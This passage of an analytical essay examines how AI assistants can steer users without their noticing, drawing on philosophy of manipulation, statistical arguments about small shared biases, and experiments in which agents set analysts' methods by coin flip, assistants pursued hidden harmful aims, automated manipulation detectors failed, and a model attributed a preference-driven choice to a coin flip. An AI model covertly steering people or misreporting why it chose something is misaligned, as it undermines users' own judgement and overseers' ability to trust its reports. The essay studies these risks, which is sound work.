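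Yudkowsky and Soares then consider a system that really is limited, one that only produces mathematical proofs for a program to check. They accept that people would hardly need to interact with its output, but doubt that any theorem would stop the next developer from building a dangerous AI. They argue that "This AI is safe" isn't a mathematical statement, and that anyone who could turn it into one would understand AI well enough to design a safe system directly. They say a worldwide ban on every other kind of AI might work, but the proofs would add nothing to the protection it provided.

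The fourth premise is the easiest to test, and the filtering experiments give evidence on both sides. Rathi and Radford's model lost its knowledge of medicine but kept nearly everything else, so developers can sometimes separate abilities that seem closely related. But they separated areas of knowledge, and Yudkowsky and Soares are concerned with skills such as planning and predicting people. The models in *Deep Ignorance* could still reason about threat-related biology when given the facts, which is much closer to the example of the cars. OpenAI's agents also used their hacking skills on a target nobody had given them, but they were trying to solve a test, so the incident supports the fourth premise more than the fifth.

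The first premise limits how much the argument proves. A system that helps find a new drug doesn't also need to stop other developers. AlphaFold has already given biologists much of what they could want from AI in predicting protein shapes, and nobody had to solve the problem of AI goals first. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that narrow systems have never changed the economy much. Computers overtook people at chess in the 1990s with little economic effect, whereas ChatGPT made people expect a large one. Their point is fair for office work and programming, where people value an assistant because it can do many things, but it is weaker for sciences with a well-defined problem and plenty of data.

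Aguirre argues that the law should stop other developers, and that limited systems should supply the benefits people would otherwise lose. This is close to the worldwide ban that Yudkowsky and Soares say could work. They are right that the protection would come from the ban, but governments may find a ban easier to agree on and keep if people can still have better medicines. Aguirre also expects AI tools to help people govern more powerful AI, which wouldn't require any single tool to save the world. Limited tools might find and repair security flaws before other developers' systems could exploit them. So far, though, general models such as Claude Mythos Preview have found the most serious flaws, which supports Yudkowsky and Soares's view that the most useful systems tend to be general.

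Their argument is therefore strong against building an extremely capable AI and relying on its limits to keep it safe while it rescues humanity, but much weaker against using limited systems for ordinary purposes. They also say only that they haven't found a narrow system that would solve the larger problem, which doesn't prove none exists.

### Influence without action

Of the four limits, only a design so narrow that the system gives no advice does much to stop an assistant from steering the people it advises. Tallam acknowledges that the proposed rules govern an agent's actions and not the model's output. The agent that steered the 50 analysts could have done so under strict permissions. Filtering is no more promising, because almost every kind of text contains attempts to persuade.

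A system that only answers questions can affect the world only by influencing people. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that "just talking" is not a narrow task, because talking well requires a broad understanding of people and the world. Even a system far weaker than the one they imagine can change what someone decides to do. The system that writes proofs largely avoids this problem because a program can check every step, so nobody has to trust its reasoning, but no program can check the analysts' choices that way. A developer could limit how many different answers the system may give, but an analyst who wants to know why one option is better needs an explanation, which is the part of the answer that persuades.

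## What it means for influence to be undetectable

An assistant that favours one of two sound options breaks no obvious rule, so anyone who wants to limit this kind of influence first has to explain what, if anything, is wrong with it. Philosophers who study manipulation disagree about how much it matters whether the influence is hidden.

### Influence, persuasion, manipulation and deception

Influence is the broadest of these terms, covering anything that changes what a person believes or does. *Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) illustrates its main kinds with the manager of a car dealership who wants her sales team to work later in summer. She can point out that customers shop later on long evenings, so anyone who stays has a better chance of earning commission. She can also offer overtime pay. Either way, the team is free to refuse. If she threatens to fire anyone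 who leaves early, she is coercing them, though they still know why they are staying. If she lacks the power to carry out that threat, she is also deceiving them, or causing them to believe something false.

Persuasion means changing what someone believes or does through communication, fairly or unfairly. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) also uses the word broadly, dividing persuasion into rational persuasion, which openly offers reasons and evidence, and manipulation. Susser and colleagues use "persuasion" only for the fair kind. A claim that an AI system is persuasive can therefore mean that it argues well, that it exploits people's weaknesses, or both.

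Manipulation bypasses or exploits a person's judgement instead of giving them reasons. For Susser and colleagues, its defining feature is that someone deliberately hides the influence. People who know that somebody is trying to sway them can take that into account. Friends who put excellent martinis in front of you when you shouldn't drink are tempting you, but you can see what they are doing. If other friends secretly agree to post articles about the calories in alcohol where you will see them, they are manipulating you, even if you already thought you should drink less.

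People can be aware of an influence and still not know its purpose. Smokers understand why there are health warnings on cigarette packets. If it turned out that the alcohol industry had bribed officials to put them there so that smokers would drink instead, the public would rightly feel manipulated. Similarly, people can know that their advice comes from an assistant without knowing what the assistant's developer hopes they will do.

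### Whether manipulation has to be hidden

The philosopher Klenk argues in *(Online) Manipulation* that people can manipulate each other openly. For example, a father repeatedly tells his daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she visits New York, and she feels so guilty that she cancels the trip. In another case, a marketing expert approaching 30 sees more and more adverts for baby products. She knows why she is seeing them, but begins to doubt her decision not to have children.

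Susser and colleagues respond to such examples by arguing that people who can't resist open pressure have been coerced, while people who can resist but give in have simply acted on bad reasons. This keeps their definition consistent but departs from ordinary usage. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) counts guilt trips, nagging and peer pressure as common forms of manipulation, and all of them are easy to notice.

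Klenk adds that unnoticed influence isn't always manipulation. A nurse who assists at an operation affects the patient, who may not know it, but isn't trying to hide anything. The example shows that a person's failure to notice an influence proves very little by itself. It doesn't refute Susser and colleagues, who require the hiding to be intentional.

Klenk also objects that the hidden-influence view makes manipulation depend on how alert the target is. On this view, a salesman who appeals to a customer's pride has not manipulated him if the customer sees through the appeal. Klenk worries that governments would then teach the public to be more alert and leave the salesmen alone. Susser and colleagues partly avoid this problem by also condemning "manipulative practices", meaning methods that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation. A regulator could act against such practices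 without proving that any particular customer was manipulated.

On Klenk's own account, manipulators try to produce an effect without caring whether their method shows people the reasons for it. He first called this influence "careless". In *Rethinking Manipulation*, he calls manipulators "indifferent" instead, because "careless" misleadingly suggested that they were lazy, when many plan meticulously. A developer would fit this description if it trained an assistant to keep users coming back and didn't care whether its answers helped them understand their choices.

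Both accounts require someone who is trying to influence people. An assistant's lean can arise from training without anyone wanting it, and Jones and Bergen note that researchers disagree about whether language models can have intentions. An accidental lean may therefore not be manipulation, even if it affects as many people as a deliberate one. The idea of unnoticed influence covers both kinds of lean, because it depends only on whether people recognise the effect and its source. It also leaves open whether the influence is wrong. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) likewise separates whether something is manipulation from whether it is wrong. In its experiment, some assistants had hidden aims meant to benefit the user.

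### Four ways in which influence escapes notice

Sometimes people don't notice they have changed their minds. Suppose a woman asks an assistant to summarise the news about a proposed tram line every week for a year. She starts mildly against the line and ends up mildly in favour, but believes she was always in favour. A note of her opinion from the start of the year would reveal the change, but not its cause.

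Other people know that they have changed their minds but think they did so on their own. Many of the 50 analysts seem to have thought this, since they repeated the agent's arguments but rarely mentioned the agent. A record of the conversation would show where the arguments came from.

People may also know where advice comes from without knowing how it is biased. In the experiment by Shen and colleagues, participants could ask an assistant everyday questions, such as whether to start investing. Some assistants had hidden instructions to steer the conversation towards something that would benefit the system's owner. Participants knew the advice came from an AI, but not what it was meant to achieve. An outside reader who knew the subject might notice that an answer played down the risks, and anyone who saw the instructions would know why.

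Influence is hardest to detect when no single conversation is enough to reveal it. Suppose small firms ask an assistant which of two equally good accounting programs to buy. A neutral assistant would recommend program A half the time, but this one recommends it 52 per cent of the time. Each answer is accurate and well argued. A single recommendation of A is almost no evidence of bias, because the biased assistant is only 1.04 times as likely as a neutral one to recommend A.

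The lean becomes visible when someone compares many conversations. In a sample of n conversations with a neutral assistant, the share recommending A typically differs from half by about

0.5 / √n.

In 100 conversations, chance typically shifts an even split between two programs by about five percentage points, enough to hide a lean of two points. In 10,000 conversations, the typical shift is only half a point, so the lean is clear. A company that holds all the conversations can therefore easily detect influence that no one could detect by reading just one. To recognize a lean, though, the company needs to know what a neutral assistant would do. An even split makes sense for two equally good programs, but people disagree about what neutral advice would look like on many real questions.

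Even after finding the lean, nobody can tell which firms it affected. If every firm follows the assistant's advice, about two in a hundred buy program A because of the lean.

### Teachers, default settings and selected facts

A good history teacher influences hundreds of pupils, and years later most of them can't say which of their ideas came from her. Her influence goes unnoticed, but it isn't manipulation on either account, because she hid nothing and gave the pupils her reasons. They can still question those reasons after forgetting who taught them. Her choice of topics is harder for them to question, because they may never learn what she left out.

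Default settings are harder to judge. Somebody has to decide which food goes at eye level in a cafeteria, and people tend to take what is closest. An assistant likewise has to mention one option first. Some people argue that because some arrangement is unavoidable, choosing one on purpose can't be manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a counterexample. Passengers on a crowded underground train can't help bumping into each other, but that doesn't entitle a man on his way to a job interview to shove a rival candidate out of the door. Similarly, a company can't justify secretly having its assistant list the company's own product first just because something must come first. It could shuffle the order instead.

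True statements can also mislead people when someone selects them to favour one side. Suppose ten equally important facts bear on whether a patient should take a medicine, five for and five against. Each fact in favour doubles the odds that taking it is the right choice, and each fact against halves them, so together they leave the odds even. An answer that gives four facts in favour and one against contains no errors. But if the patient thinks these five facts are a fair sample, the odds seem to be

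2⁴ × ½ = 8 to 1.

The patient now has a false belief about the evidence, although every statement was true. A lawyer who chose facts this way in court would mislead nobody, because everyone knows which side the lawyer is on. Jones and Bergen cite the selective use of facts as a kind of persuasion where there may be no clear boundary between rational argument and manipulation. A doctor who read the answer would notice the missing risks. But if there were 500 relevant facts, any short answer would omit most of them, and no single omission would look suspicious.

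Finally, an assistant might steer people towards something they want. Suppose a man tells his assistant that he wants to drink less. Whenever he asks about restaurants, it favours places that don't serve alcohol, without telling him why. He drinks less and is pleased. Susser and colleagues would probably call this manipulation if someone had designed the assistant to do it secretly, since it resembles the friends' plot with the articles. Many people would still see little wrong with it.

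### Whether the person would accept the influence

We can judge such cases by asking whether the person would accept the influence if they learned of it. Similarly, the philosopher Allen Wood, whom Susser and colleagues quote, thinks manipulation disrupts the ways of choosing that people "would critically endorse if they considered the matter" clearly and without error.

This test is useful because it relies on people's own standards and works even if nobody intended the influence. Most former pupils would accept what their history teacher did, while most patients would object if they learned that someone had left out the risks of a medicine. The man who wants to drink less might accept or object, which seems right because people differ in how much they mind being managed. He has to judge the method as well as the result, since he might be glad to drink less and still resent the secrecy.

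Influence may change the person who later judges it. An assistant that encourages a lonely user to depend on it may also make that user grateful. Asking what the user would have said beforehand doesn't solve the problem, because people often reject ideas that they later accept for good reasons. A better test is whether they would accept the same method if it pushed them in the opposite direction. If an analyst would have been equally happy with whichever measure the agent favoured, the analyst's approval is no evidence of whether the agent favoured a good one.

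The answer can also depend on how people learn about the influence. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) had 488 people seek advice from an assistant with a harmful hidden aim. When the screen revealed its tactics and aims during the conversation, people's beliefs moved 78 per cent less in the direction it was pushing. They also rated the assistant as less ethical and less reliable. Many people evidently resist influence once they know about it. But the assistant's aim was always harmful, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would also reject harmless or helpful influence if a warning described it as manipulation.

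A person's objection doesn't always make the influence wrong. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein gives the example of people who secretly manipulate a kidnapper to save the victim. The kidnapper would object, but that is a poor reason not to do it. Susser and colleagues agree that manipulation might be justified here, though they still count it as a harm to be weighed against the benefits.

The test can't be applied to the firms that bought accounting software. No owner can find out whether the lean changed her decision, so she can't say whether she accepts what happened to her, only whether she minds using an assistant with that lean. She might reasonably not mind, because the program works well. Millions of users could each feel the same way about a lean whose combined effect is large.

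### Why small leans might matter over the long run

The argument for taking small leans seriously has four steps:

1. One model advises an enormous number of people.
2. Its copies share the same weights, so their leans don't cancel out as those of human advisers partly do.
3. People act on the advice and write about what they have learned. Developers train later models on some of that writing, and the people who rate those models may have absorbed the same opinions.
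4. A small lean could therefore persist or grow, and gradually change what a society believes without anyone choosing or noticing it.

Suppose a thousand human advisers, each with the same number of clients, lean five percentage points in random directions. The average lean across all their clients is typically about 5/√1000, or 0.16 points. If the clients all consult one model with a five-point lean, the average is five points, about 30 times as much.

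For an assistant with 1.2 billion users, a one-percentage-point change in what people decide would affect 12 million people if every user faced the question, and 120,000 if one in a hundred did. Many of them would lose nothing, because the other option was no better. The change would matter much more in a close election, where a small shift in one direction could change the result for everyone.

How much a lean grows depends on how much of it each new model inherits. Suppose every model acquires a new lean of one point in the same direction and inherits half the lean of the model before it. The total rises from 1 to 1.5 to 1.75 and levels off at 2. If each model inherits nine tenths, the total levels off at 10. The total would grow without limit only if each model passed on its entire lean or more. A developer might also find and remove the lean, so the feedback doesn't have to end in disaster.

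*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a larger change that also requires no plot. It argues that economies, cultures and governments serve people fairly well because people deliberately influence them, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these systems depend on human work and thought. If AI replaces much of that work and thought, there will be less pressure on these systems to serve people. For instance, a government that gets most of its money from taxes on AI profits has little incentive to give its citizens a say.

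Changes in one part of society can reinforce changes in another. Companies that profit from replacing workers can use their wealth to influence politicians and public opinion, which helps them replace more workers. Kulveit and colleagues argue that humanity could permanently lose control of its future in this way, even if no AI system ever tried to seize power. They add that making each system do what its designers intend wouldn't be enough to prevent this loss of control.

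Kulveit and colleagues see the replacement of people as the main cause, and shared leans would make the problem worse. Voting and shopping can keep institutions responsive to what people want only if people form their own preferences. People would also have to recognise the danger and organise against it. Kulveit and colleagues warn that AI could give governments unprecedented influence over culture and behaviour, which might make organising harder. An accidental lean shared by millions of people could have a similar effect if it made them less concerned about the change.

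*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these gradual scenarios, argues that they all assume AI will keep improving without interruption. The argument about shared leans depends less on this assumption, because many people already take advice from assistants. But it also supports a weaker conclusion, since a society can have somewhat distorted opinions and still govern itself.

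### Competition, results and the limits of persuasion

One objection is that people can choose between competing models. If five equally popular models have leans of five points in independent directions, the average lean is typically 5/√5, or about 2.2 points. But developers train their models on similar text and often in similar ways, so the leans may not be independent. With n equally popular models, the typical average is

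L × √[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n],

where L is the size of each model's lean and ρ is the correlation between them, from 0 if they are independent to 1 if they are identical. If ρ is 0.25, five models have a typical average lean of 3.2 points, and no number of competitors could bring it below 2.5. Competition also does little to reward neutral advice if customers can't see the leans. And even if the leans cancel out across society, each one still affects the people who use that model.

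People can discover bad advice from its results, quickly if a program crashes and more slowly if an investment takes 20 years to fail. Results are a poor check when both options are sound or the disagreement is about values. Discovering the mistake also requires someone to try the alternative. If every analyst measures harvest per hectare, nobody will have the results that might have shown when another measure was more useful.

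The record of mass persuasion gives the strongest reason to doubt that undetectable influence is powerful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says Michael Phillips collected a large body of evidence that critics greatly overestimate the power of advertising. It adds that popular accounts almost certainly exaggerate the power of subliminal messages. Susser and colleagues think it unlikely that Cambridge Analytica, a firm that targeted voters using psychological profiles, decided the US presidential election. In 2024, Jones and Bergen thought AI might add little to the most persuasive messages people can already produce, or that its use by opposing sides might cancel out. They also cited studies in which tailoring messages to individuals gave only a limited advantage.

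This evidence makes it hard to believe that an assistant could persuade a whole population of anything. It does less damage to the argument about shared leans, because that argument needs only a small effect. People also know that an advert is meant to sell them something, whereas they ask an assistant for advice because they want help deciding. But a one-point lean in the advice doesn't produce a one-point change in decisions unless everyone follows it. If only a fifth of the 1.2 billion users follow it, the number of people affected falls from 12 million to 2.4 million. The concern is therefore greatest for questions on which people have no firm opinion, such as which method or product to use, and smaller for long-held political or religious beliefs.

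## Experiments on whether people notice an assistant's influence

To show that an assistant's influence went unnoticed, researchers have to establish that it changed what people did and that those people didn't realise it. They can test the first by randomly assigning people to one of two assistants that lean different ways. The two groups will be much alike, so a large difference between their decisions must come from the lean. The second is harder to establish because researchers have to infer what people noticed from what they say or leave out.

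### The choices in the farming trial

The trial with the 50 analysts addressed both parts. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who’s Aligned to Whom*, recruited specialists in causal inference, the branch of statistics that tries to work out whether one thing causes another. Each analyst had to estimate from existing records whether an advisory programme had made farms more productive, and then recommend what the fictional cooperative should do with it. This involved four choices of method. Turner lists the options, and Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями* reports how often the analysts chose the one their agent favoured:

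| Choice | Options | Followed the agent |
|---|---|---|
| What to measure | Harvest per hectare, or harvest per unit of operating cost | 92% |
| How to weight the farms | Every farm equally, or in proportion to production | 90% |
| How to make the comparison | Compare productivity after adjusting for differences between farms, or compare how much it changed over time | 82% |
| Which farms to assess | All members of the cooperative, or only those enrolled in the programme | 81% |

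These choices sound technical, but any of them could reverse the recommendation. Suppose a cooperative has two farms. One produces 900 tonnes and gains 1 per cent from the programme, and the other produces 100 tonnes and gains 9 per cent. If both farms count equally, the average gain is 5 per cent. If they count in proportion to production, it is

0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 9% = 1.8%.

Obozrevatel reports that the analysts' threshold for the improvement in productivity was 3 to 4 per cent. The invented programme is above that threshold by the first method and below it by the second. Neither result is a mistake, because the first method measures what the programme does for a typical farm and the second measures what it adds to the total harvest.

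For each analyst, separate coin flips decided which way the agent leaned on each of the four methods and on the final recommendation.

### How often the coin decided

About half of the analysts' choices would have matched the coin anyway, so the overall figure of 86 per cent is less informative than how often a choice would have changed if the coin had landed the other way. Let a be the share of analysts who choose the first option when the agent favours it, and b the share who choose it when the agent favours the second. The effect of the lean is a − b. If each lean is equally common, the share of choices that match the lean is

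½ × a + ½ × (1 − b) = 0.86,

which makes a − b equal to 0.72. Herdağdelen and colleagues report the same effect, 72 percentage points, and chance can't plausibly explain it. If no analyst chose an option just because the agent opposed it, about 72 choices in every 100 depended on the coin and the other 28 on the analyst.

Many experts start an analysis without a firm view on such questions, which may partly explain the agent's influence. But the agent could evidently also change opinions that people already held. Some analysts had stated a preference before it argued for anything. When it then favoured the other option, they switched in 60 per cent of cases, compared with 6 per cent when it agreed with them. The lower figure gives an idea of how often people change their minds for other reasons.

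The agent had much less direct effect on the final recommendation. Mediafax reports that 54 per cent of analysts recommended expanding the programme when the agent favoured this, compared with 36 per cent when it favoured the alternative. Herdağdelen and colleagues' main estimate, which also accounts for a third possible answer and for differences between participants, is 17 percentage points. If the agent's lean had no effect, a difference at least this large in the expected direction would occur by chance about 7 per cent of the time (p = 0.069), so the result was not statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent threshold.

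TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* notes that the result passes the 5 per cent threshold without the adjustment for differences between participants (p = 0.037). But both this figure and the adjusted one are one-tailed, so they ignore the possibility of an equally large difference in the opposite direction. Counting that possibility would roughly double both figures and put them above 5 per cent. With only about 25 analysts on each side, the trial couldn't distinguish a moderate effect from none. It also didn't settle whether an agent could get analysts to recommend a policy that contradicted their own estimate. The estimated effect was 23 points, but chance could explain that too (p = 0.110).

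An agent can affect a recommendation without arguing for it. In the invented cooperative, it only has to persuade the analyst to weight the farms by production. The estimate then falls below the threshold, and the analyst rejects the programme. Herdağdelen and colleagues found signs of this in the real data. Among analysts who recommended either expanding or ending the programme, the agent's leans on the four methods alone predicted 82 per cent of the recommendations. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61 per cent of the time.

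This analysis was exploratory, so it deserves less confidence than the preregistered results. Four coins can divide 50 people into 16 groups of about three, and some patterns will appear by chance in groups that small. Still, it would be surprising if the leans had no effect on the recommendations, because the leans largely determined the methods, the methods determined the estimate, and the analysts compared the estimate with a threshold.

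### What the analysts said afterwards

After the task, the analysts recalled most of their decisions accurately. When they had to justify those decisions, 77 per cent repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15 per cent mentioned the agent in any answer.

The second figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the analysts may have known that the agent influenced them and not mentioned it. People who justify a choice normally give their reason without saying where they got it. A doctor explaining a prescription, for example, doesn't usually name the lecturer who first recommended the drug, even if she remembers him. Still, anyone who read the analysts' justifications would have had little reason to suspect the agent's influence.

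The 52 per cent of respondents who thought the recommendation was more their own than the agent's may have been partly right. The agent's direct effect on the recommendation was small and uncertain, and an analyst who compared an estimate with a threshold did make that last decision. But they could easily overlook the agent's part in producing the estimate.

Obozrevatel reports that the agent had about as much influence on the analysts who claimed the recommendation as their own as on those who gave the agent most of the credit. According to Mediafax, analysts who followed the agent closely were also about as confident in their conclusions as the others. If people could sense how much the agent had affected their work, those who followed it most should have claimed less of the result or felt less sure of it.

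### Faster work and fewer errors

Another 11 analysts chose to work without an agent. Their median time was 90 minutes, compared with 65 for those who had one. Six of the 11 (55 per cent) made serious methodological errors, compared with three of the 50 (6 per cent) who had an agent. Mediafax, which reports these figures, says the researchers warned that the groups weren't comparable, because the analysts who worked alone had less experience on average. Inexperienced people could well be slower and make more mistakes whether or not they have an agent. Recruiting more volunteers for each group wouldn't solve this, and the researchers would have to decide at random who got an agent.

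The main result doesn't have this weakness, because all 50 analysts had an agent and only the coins differed. It also doesn't depend on what analysts prefer when they work alone. Even if all of them would measure harvest per hectare, that choice would match a fair coin only half the time.

The error figures also concern a different kind of question. A serious methodological error is wrong whoever makes it, so an agent that prevents such errors helps its user. The coins settled questions that had no wrong answer. An agent can give excellent guidance on the first kind of question and arbitrary guidance on the second, and the person using it may find it hard to tell when the conversation has moved from one to the other.

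### Hidden aims in everyday advice

The agents in the farming trial were honest, and their users were specialists. Sabour and colleagues (2025) instead studied 233 ordinary people making financial and emotional decisions, some of them with assistants that were working against them. These assistants had a hidden aim, and some were also instructed to use psychological strategies. According to Shen and colleagues' summary, people exposed to hidden aims shifted towards harmful options, and the aim alone was nearly as effective as the aim combined with explicit strategies.

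An assistant that knows what it is supposed to steer someone toward apparently doesn't need a list of manipulative tactics to do it, which is a problem for any safeguard that looks for manipulative wording. *The Hidden Puppet Master*, by Shen and colleagues, reports more evidence of this problem from an experiment with 1,035 people in the United States and Britain. For example, a participant who wanted to ask about investing first rated, from 0 to 100, the claim that investing more money is generally beneficial, even in high-risk investments. Participants then exchanged five to ten rounds of messages with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, and rated the claim again.

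The researchers randomly assigned people to six versions of the assistant. Each version had a harmful hidden aim, a helpful one or none, and either did or didn't use a questionnaire about the person to tailor its answers. For example, if someone said they were lonely, an assistant with a harmful aim might encourage them to depend on it, while one with a helpful aim might offer support and leave them free to decide what to do. Other harmful aims included selling products, collecting personal data and putting productivity before well-being.

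Shen and colleagues then applied four existing automated methods for detecting manipulation or judging persuasion to the conversations. The results didn't correlate with how far people's beliefs had moved, so a conversation that looked harmless could still have had a large effect. Language models asked to predict the change in belief directly did somewhat better. Their predictions had a correlation of about 0.3 to 0.5 with the real changes, which means they accounted for about 9 to 25 per cent of the variation. Some models consistently overestimated the changes, and others underestimated them.

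The detectors may have failed partly because the researchers compared the scores with the size of each change, whatever its direction. A person who moved ten points away from the assistant's aim counted the same as one who moved ten points towards it. Obvious pressure might persuade some people and put others off, so a detector could recognise pressure well but still predict poorly how it affects a particular person.

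The results may not be specific to one model. When the researchers repeated the experiment on 115 people with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, beliefs shifted by almost exactly the same amount. But participants reported their beliefs on a slider, and a changed rating may not change what someone does. For example, someone who rates risky investments more favourably after ten minutes with an assistant may still not move their savings.

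### A disadvantage that only a comparison reveals

People can also lose out without noticing when an AI acts for them instead of advising them. In Anthropic's Project Deal, AI agents negotiated on people's behalf. Anthropic reported that people with weaker agents did worse and didn't realise it.

If an agent sells someone's bicycle for $60 when a better agent would have got $70, the seller sees a completed sale at a believable price, and nothing about the sale shows that they could have got $10 more. Only someone who could compare many sales by both agents would find the difference. Reading the negotiation more carefully might not help, since the weaker agent may have been polite, honest and reasonable throughout.

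This isn't influence in the same sense as in the farming trial, because the weaker agent needn't have changed what its owner believed or wanted. It is still relevant because people generally care about getting a good price, and they didn't notice. This removes an explanation that might otherwise seem sufficient for the analysts' case, that they overlooked the agent's influence because they had no reason to care which sound method they used.

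### How persuasive AI has become

Several experiments have measured how strongly AI can persuade people, which is a different question from whether people notice the influence. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, found that AI systems out-persuaded debating champions. The systems were also nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. The donations are especially good evidence because people gave up money rather than just reporting a new opinion.

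Earlier experiments had similar results. Shen and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Durmus and others in which the best models were nearly as persuasive as people on unfamiliar policy questions. They also cite a 2025 experiment by Salvi and others. In multi-round debates, models that knew a few basic facts about their opponents were markedly more persuasive than people. At least for conversations, these results together weaken Jones and Bergen's 2024 suggestion that AI might add little to human persuasion.

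But a strong influence can be obvious. Someone who gives money after talking to a canvasser knows who asked for it, and may be glad to have been asked. In a debate, everyone knows that each side is trying to win. And a weak influence, like the two-point lean between accounting programs, can go unnoticed. Ranking systems by persuasiveness therefore doesn't show which ones people should worry about most when they ask for neutral advice.

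The 86 per cent in the farming trial also isn't comparable with figures for political persuasion or fundraising. The agents in the trial only had to argue for a sound method to analysts who often had no strong view and had to choose something. That is much easier than changing someone's vote or getting them to give money. The analysts would probably have been far harder to persuade if the agent had argued for a method they considered wrong.

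### Instructed leans and natural ones

In the experiments on advice, the researchers gave the assistants their leans or aims so they could compare people who had received different versions. These experiments don't show how strong an assistant's leans are when nobody has chosen them. Herdağdelen and colleagues deliberately made the leans in their experiment unusually strong, whereas a developer's ordinary model might only state a preference once and mention the alternative.

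There is some evidence that models have leanings of their own. *Value Leakage* (2026) argues that a model's values silently shape its answers. In one of its tests, a model is asked to choose randomly between options. A grader reads the model's reasoning and counts the choice as influenced if a stated preference determined it. For example, the model might choose an option because it is safer, then tell the user that a coin flip picked it, making the choice look neutral. Shen and colleagues also cite Contro and others, who found that chatbots often produced manipulative text even when their instructions seemed harmless.

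Neither result shows how much natural leans change what people do, and a trial the size of the farming one would probably be too small to measure it. If a natural lean had a tenth of the effect, or about 7 points instead of 72, the analysts would match it 53.5 per cent of the time instead of 86. Fifty analysts making four choices each produce 200 choices, and chance alone typically moves an even split of 200 by 3.5 percentage points, as much as the lean would. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the lean at the usual standard of significance, researchers would need about 1,600 choices, or 400 analysts, even if every choice were independent of the others. Recruiting 400 specialists for an hour's work or more is expensive, which may be one reason for studying exaggerated leans first.

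### One session and long use

The farming trial lasted about an hour, and the conversations in *The Hidden Puppet Master* lasted only a few rounds. People who use the same assistant every day might become more vulnerable to its biases, because it has usually been right and checking it starts to seem pointless. They might also become less vulnerable, because an analyst who hears the same argument for harvest per hectare on ten projects in a row may start to suspect that the agent always makes it.

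There is a little evidence on how long the influence of one conversation lasts. Shen and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Costello and others in which an AI changed people's beliefs and the changes persisted after the conversation ended. That makes it less likely that such effects wear off within hours, but it isn't evidence about repeated use. A year of advice could change people's beliefs more than one conversation does, or by about the same amount if the first conversation had already persuaded everyone the AI could persuade.

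The setting may matter as much as the length. The farming cooperative was fictional, so nobody would lose money if an analyst chose carelessly. With a real client, an analyst might try both weightings and report that the answer depended on which one was used. But real work also has deadlines, and Anthropic's employees already get more output from their agents than they can comfortably read. Under that pressure, people may pay less attention to an agent's suggestion than the participants did, who knew they were in a study.

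### Choices and reports about choices

The analysts' choices and the donations to the canvassers' rival show what people did, whereas the main effect in *The Hidden Puppet Master* is based on participants' ratings of their own beliefs on a slider. Someone who guesses what the experiment is about may move the slider to please the researchers. Shen and colleagues asked distracting questions at the start to make this less likely. They also had participants describe in their own words what had influenced them.

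Reports are still needed to tell whether people noticed the influence, because behaviour alone can't show this. An analyst who knowingly followed the agent and one who absorbed its argument without realising it would both count as matching the coin. The most convincing evidence combines reports with behaviour. In the farming trial, matches with the coin showed how much influence the agent had, and the analysts' sense of ownership was a poor guide to that influence.

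### Whether the analysts were just being sensible

Perhaps the analysts knew what they were doing. Both methods were sound, and a competent agent made a good argument for one of them. A busy person might reasonably think that either would do and accept the suggestion. TecnoAndroid similarly argues that following a convincing and methodologically sound argument doesn't in itself mean giving up one's intellectual independence. Herdağdelen and colleagues also leave open whether the analysts were persuaded or simply went along.

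Much of the evidence fits the explanation that the analysts saved their effort for the decisions where it mattered. They lost no accuracy by following the agent, because both options were defensible. They resisted it in two fifths of the cases where it contradicted a view they had already stated. The agent also had far less direct effect on the final recommendation, where the analysts had an estimate and a threshold to go by.

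The explanation fits less well with what people said afterwards. If they had knowingly left a choice to the agent, they should have been more inclined to give it credit, yet the agent influenced those who claimed the recommendation as their own about as strongly. They might have been reluctant to admit how much they had relied on it, as the estate agents were in the experiment with manipulated prices. In that case they concealed the influence rather than failing to notice it, but a client who relied on their account of the recommendation would be misled either way.

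The analysts also couldn't have known that a coin flip had decided which method the agent favored. If the coin had landed the other way, the agent would have made an equally good case for the other method. Deferring to an adviser makes sense when the adviser's preference is a sign that one option is better. Given what they knew, the analysts reasonably assumed this was true of the agent, and its honest arguments gave them no way to find out that it wasn't.

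If people defer to an AI sensibly, they should stop when its advice is bad. TecnoAndroid describes five experiments by Walter Quattrociocchi, Chiara Marcoccia and Valerio Capraro that tested people with deliberately wrong AI suggestions. The 3,132 participants answered difficult questions and could always say they didn't know. When they saw a suggestion, they were much less willing to say so. Their accuracy fell to about a third of what it was without the AI, while their confidence almost doubled. Paying them for correct answers and penalising wrong ones reduced the effect only slightly.

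Those participants may have deferred out of a reasonable habit, since the assistants they use at home are usually right. But the penalties gave them good reason to be careful, and they could always say they didn't know. Sabour and colleagues' participants also moved towards options that were bad for them. Sensible deference therefore can't fully explain why people follow AI advice, though it may explain much of what the analysts did, since they were experts and their agents were honest.

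Researchers can study the question among experts in medicine, where some treatment decisions are better than others. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) concerns sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Clinicians received AI advice on all but one randomly chosen case, which showed how they decided without help. The researchers separated the cases with good advice from those with poor advice, and estimated how well the clinicians would have done by always following the AI. Clinicians who defer sensibly should follow good advice more often than poor advice, and do better than if they always followed it. The farming trial couldn't include this comparison because its researchers had made sure that neither option was poor.

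AI can also change people's minds for the better. Shen and colleagues cite Hewitt and others, who found that language models moved political opinions in the same general direction as deliberative polls, in which members of the public study and discuss an issue before giving their views. If people would reach much the same conclusion after careful discussion, the AI seems to be informing them more than tricking them.

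In the farming trial, many analysts probably had good reasons to accept the agent's suggestions but still underestimated how much of the analysis those suggestions had determined. Sensible deference would make their behaviour easier to excuse, but the cooperative still wouldn't have learned from it that a different coin flip could have led to a different recommendation.

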